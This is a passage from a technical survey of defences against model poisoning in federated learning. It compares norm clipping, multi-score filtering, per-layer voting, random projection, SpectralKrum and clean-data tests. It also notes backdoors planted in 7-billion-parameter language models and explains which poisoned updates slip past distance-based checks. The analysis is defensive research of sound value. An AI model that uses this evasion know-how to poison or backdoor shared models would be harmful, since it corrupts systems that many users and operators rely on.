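$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its parameters are the input weights 1 and 5 and the output weights 2 and −3, which form the vector $(1, 5, 2, -3)$. Swapping the hidden units gives $(5, 1, -3, 2)$. The two vectors have length 6.2, lie 9.1 apart and have a cosine of −0.05. The function is exactly the same, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. A layer with 100 hidden units has about $10^{158}$ such orderings.

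The distance between the two versions still matters when a server averages them. For positive $x$, both versions of the network compute $-13x$, but the average of their parameters is $(3, 3, -0.5, -0.5)$, which gives a network that computes $-3x$. Averaging two models that behave identically can therefore produce a model that behaves differently. Rejecting the swapped version because of its distance would prevent this change, even though that version behaves the same as the original on its own. This problem is unlikely among honest participants, because they all start each round from the same model and seldom move far enough from it to reorder its units.

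Small updates that greatly change a model's behaviour, as the harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B did, are more dangerous than large updates that have little effect. Chen, Xu and colleagues planted backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models using LoRA matrices with only 0.24% as many parameters as the model itself.

Differences between participants' models also vary by layer. In *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) had ten participants train a four-layer digit classifier separately on uneven data. The weights remained most similar in the layers near the input and differed most in the last layer, which the researchers attribute to the participants' different mixes of labels. They compared whole weights after 1,000 steps without averaging, so the gap between layers could be smaller in ordinary federated training.

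A distance computed over the whole update can miss a change confined to the last layer. In the smallest network of Gur-Ari and colleagues, that layer holds 1,010 of about 90,000 parameters. If every parameter has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting each of the 1,010 by $0.5\sigma$ raises the squared distance for the whole network by only 0.6 standard deviations, too little to stand out. The same shift raises the squared distance for the last layer alone by 5.6 standard deviations. The advantage of measuring that layer separately shrinks if honest participants with unusual labels also differ most there, because benign updates then vary more in that layer than this calculation assumes.

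### Attacks with few hostile participants

Most of the attack experiments gave the attackers between 10% and 50% of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares are unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Google's Android keyboard had about a billion installations, so a 25% share would be 250 million devices. To alter updates directly, an attacker has to buy or break into phones, evade security software and keep up with changes to the app. Someone able to do that on a large number of phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

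They put the realistic limit at 0.01% of participants for attackers who alter updates directly, and at 0.1% for those who can only feed false data to an honest training program. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. The limits are estimates based on surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of hostile devices. Two of the four authors work at Google.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of participants is hostile and the server limits the length of each update to $\tau$, attackers move the average by at most $\varepsilon\tau$ per round in expectation. Over 5,000 rounds, this adds up to at most $0.5\tau$ for a share of 0.01%, $5\tau$ for 0.1%, and $1{,}000\tau$ for 20%. When the share is small enough to keep this total low, the direction of the poisoned updates, which cosine scores are meant to assess, hardly matters.

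Limiting the length of updates worked well in the experiments. With 1% of participants hostile, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, whether the defence was a limit on length, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With 0.1% hostile and 5,000 rounds of training, attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points under the limit on length and not at all under the other two defences.

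The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look. The paper's introduction reports that when 0.01% of participants altered their updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a set of shopping records. For handwriting, the introduction reports a fall of 10 points, but the results section reports a fall of about 2.

More importantly, these figures compare the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. The attack on plain averaging uses an update so long that it ruins the model as soon as the server includes it. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% hostile, the server includes such an update in about one round in 200. A model that reached 80% accuracy before collapsing would still be recorded at 80%. An operator who saved the best version could still use it, but could not safely continue training. Shejwalkar and colleagues note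 that production systems may use up to 5,000 participants per round. At that size, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker.

Rejecting updates is also harder to justify when few participants are hostile. If a threshold flags 1.1% of honest updates and every hostile one, and 0.01% of participants are hostile, the server rejects about 110 honest updates for each hostile one. If 20% are hostile, it rejects more than 20 hostile updates for each honest one. A rule that looks accurate in a typical attack experiment could, in a real system, mostly reject honest updates from unusual users.

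This reassurance is limited because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, which FoolsGold was meant to defend against. They also consider only attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor may need less influence because it doesn't have to undo what the honest participants agree on.

Sun and colleagues provide the main reassuring evidence on backdoors. They found that clipping worked against their attack, and that the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of participants were hostile. The honest participants in their experiments held correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, which helped to undo the damage. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks might exist within the same limit on update length.

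A replication found that clipping was much less effective on other tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment, in which an undefended backdoor worked about 88% of the time. Limiting update length to 5 and adding a little random noise reduced this to 16%. In a model trained on Reddit comments, however, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. In a model that judged the sentiment of tweets, a limit of 15 left a success rate of about 43%, and adding noise lowered it only to 35%. The limits are not comparable across these networks, because the typical length of an update depends on the model and the training. Tighter limits might have worked better, but perhaps only with the loss of ordinary accuracy that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found.

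Groups of companies or hospitals that train a model together have at most about 100 members, so one hostile member makes up at least about 1% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues still dismiss direct manipulation of updates in this setting, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to break into a member's systems or persuade it to risk prosecution. The recent attacks on language models used seven to ten participants, of whom two to four were hostile. How relevant these attacks are depends largely on whether the argument about contracts holds, since a group open to strangers would have no such protection.

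Those attacks, like the earlier ones, took place in simulations, and newer tests on phone-scale systems still tend to assume that a large share of participants is hostile. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 participants, 1% of whom train in each round. Against SignGuard, a defence that filters updates by the signs of their coordinates, the attack lowered accuracy by 22 points when 5% of participants were hostile and by 73 points when 20% were. The smallest hostile share tested was 1%, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for this kind of attack.

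## Trials of scores that look beyond whole-vector distance

A score for the whole vector doesn't show which parameters changed, which way they moved, or how the change affects the model. Researchers have tried to recover this information by scoring parts of the update, combining several scores, learning which update directions are normal, and testing the model. Most of the trials used small image networks and simulated participants.

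### Scoring a random half of the parameters

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack, Faker. The server waits until every model has arrived, then picks some of the parameters at random and computes its usual score on those alone. It picks a new set each round, so attackers can't know in advance which parameters it will score.

In the trial, the server scored about half the parameters. There were 100 participants, each with images from five classes, and 10, 20 or 50 of the participants were attackers. With 20 attackers, FLTrust's reported error on MNIST fell from 0.90 to 0.10, and FLAME's on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.90 to 0.19. Both reduced errors were within 0.01 of the error without an attack.

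The benchmark was a server that tests every model on clean data and rejects those with an abnormal error rate. Random sampling matched it to two decimal places in all 54 combinations of defence, dataset and number of attackers. That could happen if both methods rejected every poisoned model and no honest one, but such perfect detection is hard to reconcile with the geometry.

Faker spreads its changes over many parameters, so a sample of half the parameters gives about half the full squared distance for a poisoned model, as it does for an honest one. With a million parameters and Gaussian differences, doubling the sample's squared distance typically gives the full squared distance to within 0.2%. Cosine similarity also barely changes, because the dot product and both squared lengths are roughly halved.

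The result for ShieldFL is the hardest to explain. Faker attacked this defence by multiplying the whole model by one large factor, which leaves its cosine similarity to any reference unchanged on every subset of the parameters. Sampling the parameters therefore can't expose the attack, yet the error on MNIST reportedly fell from 0.90 to 0.09. Something other than the sampled cosine must have exposed those models, and the paper doesn't identify it.

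Sampling does affect a change to a single parameter, because a random half of the parameters misses that change half the time. The earlier attacker leaves out the usual noise and raises one of a million parameters by $1{,}000\sigma$. On the sampled half, honest updates lie about $1{,}000\sigma$ apart. The poisoned update lies about $1{,}225\sigma$ from them if the sample includes the changed parameter, but only about $707\sigma$ if it doesn't. When the sample misses the change, the poisoned update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum would select it and the whole shift would enter the shared model.

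If an update had to pass on ten separate samples, the chance that all ten would miss that parameter would fall to about one in a thousand. This requirement would not help detect a change spread over many parameters.

### Three scores at once

The ratio of Manhattan to Euclidean distance measures how widely a change is spread, which neither distance measures alone. In the earlier example, 10,000 changes of 0.01 and a single change of 1 have the same Euclidean distance, but their Manhattan distances are 100 and 1.

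Huang and colleagues' defence uses Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance, and the cosine between each participant's whole model and the shared one. For each score, the server adds up how far a participant's value is from everyone else's. It then whitens the three totals so that unusual combinations stand out. If the two distance totals normally rise together, a participant with a high total for only one of them looks suspicious even if that total isn't extreme. The server drops the participants who deviate most and averages the updates from the rest.

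Huang and colleagues tested the scores separately and together on CIFAR-10. In one attack, the poisoned model stays within a fixed Euclidean distance of the shared model. The harder "edge-case" version also uses rare trigger images that honest participants are unlikely to have. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Scores used | Distance-limited attack | Edge-case version |
|---|---|---|
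| None (plain averaging) | 14.4% | 55.1% |
| Manhattan | 25.6% | 64.8% |
| Euclidean | 17.8% | 54.1% |
| Cosine | 30.0% | 66.8% |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 28.6% | 67.4% |
| Manhattan and cosine | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| Euclidean and cosine | 16.1% | 63.8% |
| All three | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Each score used alone did about as badly as no defence, or worse, possibly because a filter that discards honest updates gives the remaining attackers more influence. Using all three scores together nearly eliminated both backdoors, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 86.9%, compared with 87.1% under plain averaging. The defence also cut the success rate of a backdoor in a tweet-sentiment model from 89.2% to 5.8%.

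Whitening was essential. When Huang and colleagues instead divided each score by its largest value, the edge-case backdoor worked 62.2% of the time even with all three scores. This suggests that the useful signal was in how the scores vary together. The spread of the change alone wasn't enough, since the two distances that measure spread failed without the third score.

Each added score removes only one free dimension, so three scores leave 999,997 in a model with a million parameters. Reversing the sign of some changes, or moving them to other parameters, leaves both distances unchanged. The attacks in the main tests also predated the defence. Some controlled Euclidean distance, but none was designed to match all three scores.

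### Scoring each layer separately

Splitting the vector recovers some information about where a change is. If every parameter has equal, independent noise, measuring a layer with $m$ of the $d$ parameters on its own leaves out the noise in all the others. The layer's own score therefore shows a shift confined to that layer

$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

times as clearly. For the last layer in the earlier example, this factor is 9.4.

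Per-layer scores do worse than a whole-vector score when the attacker spreads the shift evenly across layers. With 16 layers of equal size, each layer's score shows such a shift only a quarter as clearly as the whole-vector score does. Using more scores also produces more false alarms. If each of 16 layer scores independently flags 1% of honest participants, about 15% of them will be flagged at least once.

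*Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that checks each layer separately and combines the results by vote. In each layer, the server gives every participant an index of suspicion based on cosine similarity. It starts with a threshold of 0.9 and lowers it in steps of 0.1 until at least one participant reaches it. The server flags the participants who reach the threshold, unless they make up half or more of the total, in which case it flags nobody in that layer. It then looks for participants flagged in every layer. If there are none, it lowers the number of layers required until at least one participant qualifies. It also tracks flags over many rounds and reduces the influence of repeated suspects.

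The vote reduces false alarms but loses some of the benefit of splitting. In each round, the server flags only the participants with the most votes. An attacker who changes a single layer gets one vote, and is not flagged if an honest participant with unusual data gets two.

In the trial, 32 of 128 participants were hostile, and the server picked 32 participants per round. The defence caught 92.8% of the hostile updates and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the honest ones. Other defences, on average, caught 67.3% and wrongly flagged 33.4%. In a typical round with 8 hostile and 24 honest participants, the defence would catch about 7.4 attackers instead of 5.4 and wrongly flag about 1.5 honest participants instead of 8.

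The gain in accuracy was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the better of the defence's two versions reached 60.4% to 61.0% under five attacks, while FLTrust reached 59.1% to 60.0%. All five attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so Yan and colleagues leave open whether scoring by layer would expose a backdoor.

### Scoring the most unusual parameters

FL-OA, the scheme with an outside auditor, selects individual parameters instead of layers. For each participant, the auditor ranks the parameters by

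$$|u_j| + \frac{\big|\,|u_j| - m_j\,\big|}{m_j},$$

where $u_j$ is the participant's change to parameter $j$ and $m_j$ is the median size of that change across participants. It keeps the top 30%. If the median size is 0.01, a change of 0.05 scores $0.05 + 4 = 4.05$, while a change of ordinary size scores only 0.01.

The auditor then computes the cosine between the participant's changes to the selected parameters and its own update, trained on clean data. It keeps all the parameters in its own update, so the score also depends on where the unusual changes are. If the selected parameters account for 10% of the squared length of the auditor's update, the score can't exceed $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. A participant whose most unusual changes are in parameters that clean training barely changes therefore gets little weight. This helps against local changes that would have little effect on a whole-vector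 cosine.

The ranking ignores signs, however, so a change of −0.01 where all the other updates have +0.01 looks ordinary and usually won't be selected. Once the auditor has set the weights, the server averages the whole updates, including the 70% of parameters that the auditor didn't score.

Zhang and colleagues separately measured the effect of scoring only selected parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with half the participants hostile. Across 12 settings, scoring 30% of the parameters instead of all of them changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +4.2 percentage points, an average gain of 1.9. Removing FL-OA's changes to participants' training lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 12.8 points, so most of the benefit came from those changes rather than the finer score.

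For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues caution against using accuracy to compare FL-OA's defence with others. Even without attackers, FL-OA reached 55.5% on evenly divided CIFAR-100, while the other schemes reached 38% to 44%. The drop in accuracy caused by an attack is a fairer measure, and FL-OA's drop was usually smaller than the others'. In one exception, when half the participants sent random noise on CIFAR-10, FL-OA lost 12.1 to 16.5 points, while AlignIns, a rival that needs no auditor, lost 12.0 to 15.9.

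Random noise is also a poor test of whether high dimension is the problem. In a network with 20 million parameters, the cosine between zero-mean noise and any fixed reference has a standard deviation of about 0.0002. Even a whole-vector score would therefore give an honest update with a cosine of just 0.01 about 45 times the weight of a typical noise vector.

### Random projection saves time but keeps the blind spots

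If high dimension causes trouble, compressing the updates before comparing them might help. The usual method is random projection, which multiplies every update by the same $k \times d$ random matrix $P$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/k$.

For any vector $v$, each entry of $Pv$ then has mean 0 and variance $\|v\|^2/k$. There are $k$ entries, so the squared length of $Pv$ averages exactly $\|v\|^2$, and its typical relative error is about $\sqrt{2/k}$. With $k = 4{,}096$, that is 2.2% for the squared length and 1.1% for the length. The difference between two projected updates is the projection of their difference, so the projection preserves distances between updates as accurately as it preserves lengths.

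Projection doesn't help to tell poisoned updates from honest ones, because if two updates are equally far from a reference, they remain about equally far from it after projection. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, point out that projection also mixes all the parameters together and destroys information about individual ones, so it can't be used with a coordinate-wise median.

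Projection can make poisoned updates even harder to detect. With a million parameters and equal, independent noise in each, projecting to 4,096 dimensions adds random error much larger than the natural variation in distance. The shift needed to raise the squared distance by one standard deviation then grows from $37.6\sigma$ to about $149\sigma$. If honest updates vary in only 100 directions, their distances already vary by 7%, so the extra error hardly matters.

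Zuo and colleagues designed their method to save time. With 50 participants, it made four distance-based rules run 1.4 to 121 times as fast, with the largest gains for Krum. Accuracy usually changed little. The original rule failed to produce a working model in 11 of the 128 settings in the main comparisons, and the projected version failed in the same 11.

Bulyan lost the most accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven data and 30% hostile participants, its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 43.8%. The projected version only assigns a weight to each whole update, so it can't do Bulyan's check of each coordinate in the original model. This would help an attacker who makes one enormous change.

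The theoretical guarantee is also looser than one would expect from the measured accuracy. The attackers' part of the bound on squared error can grow by a factor of $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest relative error in squared distance. For 50 participants, 100 rounds, $k = 4{,}096$ and 95% confidence, the theorem gives $\epsilon \approx 0.54$ and a factor of about 3.4.

Saving time matters most when the server must not see individual updates. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABBR, a system in which each participant splits its model into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. If the servers don't collude, they can compute distances together without either one seeing the model. Running FLAME this way took 14,840 seconds per round (about four hours)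 for 32 participants and a network with 11 million parameters. Projection to 2,332 dimensions reduced that to about 133 seconds.

ABBR's results show the same detection failures before and after projection. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold accepted every poisoned model both times. In one attack, the backdoor's success rate still fell from 92% to 2.7%, because ABBR also shortens any accepted update longer than the median to the length of the shortest one. RandEigen also uses random projection for speed, but it separates poisoned updates from benign ones through the spectral filtering that follows.

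### Learning the normal directions from past updates

SpectralKrum also compresses updates, but it uses data to choose which directions to keep. The server stores the last 50 combined updates, sets aside the longest tenth and the shortest tenth, and finds the main directions in which the rest vary. It selects several new updates by applying Krum's distances to their coordinates along those directions. It then measures how much of each selected update lies outside the directions. The server rejects an update if that part is longer than nearly all the corresponding parts of past combined updates. Finally, it averages the remaining updates.

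Measuring the part of an update that lies outside the usual directions recovers information about direction that a distance discards, so a change there stands out even if its length is ordinary. The method depends on honest updates staying close to those directions, which past combined updates may not show well. An average of five updates with independent noise contains only 45% as much noise as a single update, so a limit based on averages may reject honest individual updates. If no selected update passes, the server keeps the one with the smallest part outside the usual directions.

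The published settings call for 50 directions, but the 40 or so updates left after trimming can't define that many. According to the text, the server should then fall back on a coordinate-wise median. The results differ from the median's, so the experiments presumably used fewer directions.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on a network of about 10,000 parameters, using very uneven CIFAR-10 data. Ten participants trained in each round, and two of them were hostile. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds.

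| Setting | SpectralKrum | Multi-Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44.5% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| Reversed updates | 49.7% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Attack that imitates the learned directions | 49.7% | 51.0% | 39.6% |
| Attack that slowly shifts the learned directions | 47.5% | 47.5% | 54.7% |
| Small shifts within normal variation | 48.7% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| False labels | 39.0% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
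| Backdoor | 47.2% | 50.7% | 57.5% |

SpectralKrum scored far above ordinary Krum's 26% to 28%. It also beat the geometric median by ten points under the attack that imitates the learned directions. But Multi-Krum, which averages several updates without learning any directions, matched or beat SpectralKrum in every row, up to rounding. Much of the gain over Krum may therefore come from averaging.

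False labels caused the clearest failure. Tripathi and colleagues explain that training on them produces updates that stay largely within the normal directions, so the part outside those directions doesn't reveal the attack. The same applies to backdoors. The table reports only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the backdoors worked. SpectralKrum took 1.3 seconds per round, and Multi-Krum took 0.008.

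### Testing the model on clean data

A server with clean examples can test how each update affects the model's behaviour instead of measuring distance or similarity. It adds the update to the shared model, runs the examples through the result and rejects the update if the error is abnormally high. This catches a harmful change whether it affects one parameter or a million, and it ignores parameter differences that don't affect behaviour.

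The benchmark in Wang and colleagues' trial used this kind of clean-data test. With 20 attackers on CIFAR-10, it reduced the error under norm clipping from 0.90 to 0.52, the same as without an attack. With 50 attackers, the error was 0.53. Like a trusted reference, a clean-data test doesn't need an honest majority. The exact match with random sampling casts some doubt on these figures too. None of the other trials described here tested the method.

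The error on clean data is also a single number that many different updates can share, so a backdoor can escape the test unless the server's examples happen to include the attacker's trigger. Huang and colleagues make this point about FLTrust, whose clean dataset is unlikely to contain the rare inputs used in edge-case backdoors.

More detailed tests help with some attacks. For example, measuring the error on each class separately would clearly reveal the earlier attack that turned 1s into 7s. Slow damage is harder to see, because an attack that lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points per round would change only one answer in 100 about every five rounds.

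Honest participants can also fail the test. Someone whose data contain only two of the ten digits may send a model that has become worse at the other eight. Suitable clean data are also hard to get, especially for systems that train on phones. Tripathi and colleagues point out that the server in such systems has no labelled data.

Finally, the server needs each participant's model, which secure aggregation hides. ABBR splits models between two servers so that they can compare distances privately. Testing behaviour this way would take much more computation, because the servers would have to run every example through every hidden model. Even without such protection, the clean-data test in Wang and colleagues' trial took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, while scoring random parameters took less than 0.04 seconds.

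### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of parameters | A large change to one parameter, if the sample includes it | Very little computation, but misses that parameter half the time |
| Manhattan, Euclidean and cosine together | Unusual combinations of the three scores | Little computation; needs mostly honest participants |
| Separate score for each layer | A change concentrated in one layer | More chances of a false alarm; a vote reduces them but can hide a local change |
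| Most unusual parameters (FL-OA) | Changes of unusual size, and whether they agree with clean training | An auditor with suitable data who sees every update; changes to participants' training |
| Random projection | Nothing beyond distance | Saves time, but adds random error and removes information about single parameters |
| Directions learned from past updates (SpectralKrum) | Changes outside the usual directions | About 160 times Multi-Krum's computing time; a history of combined updates |
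| Test on clean data | Any change that raises the error on the test examples | Representative clean data, access to every model and more computation per round |
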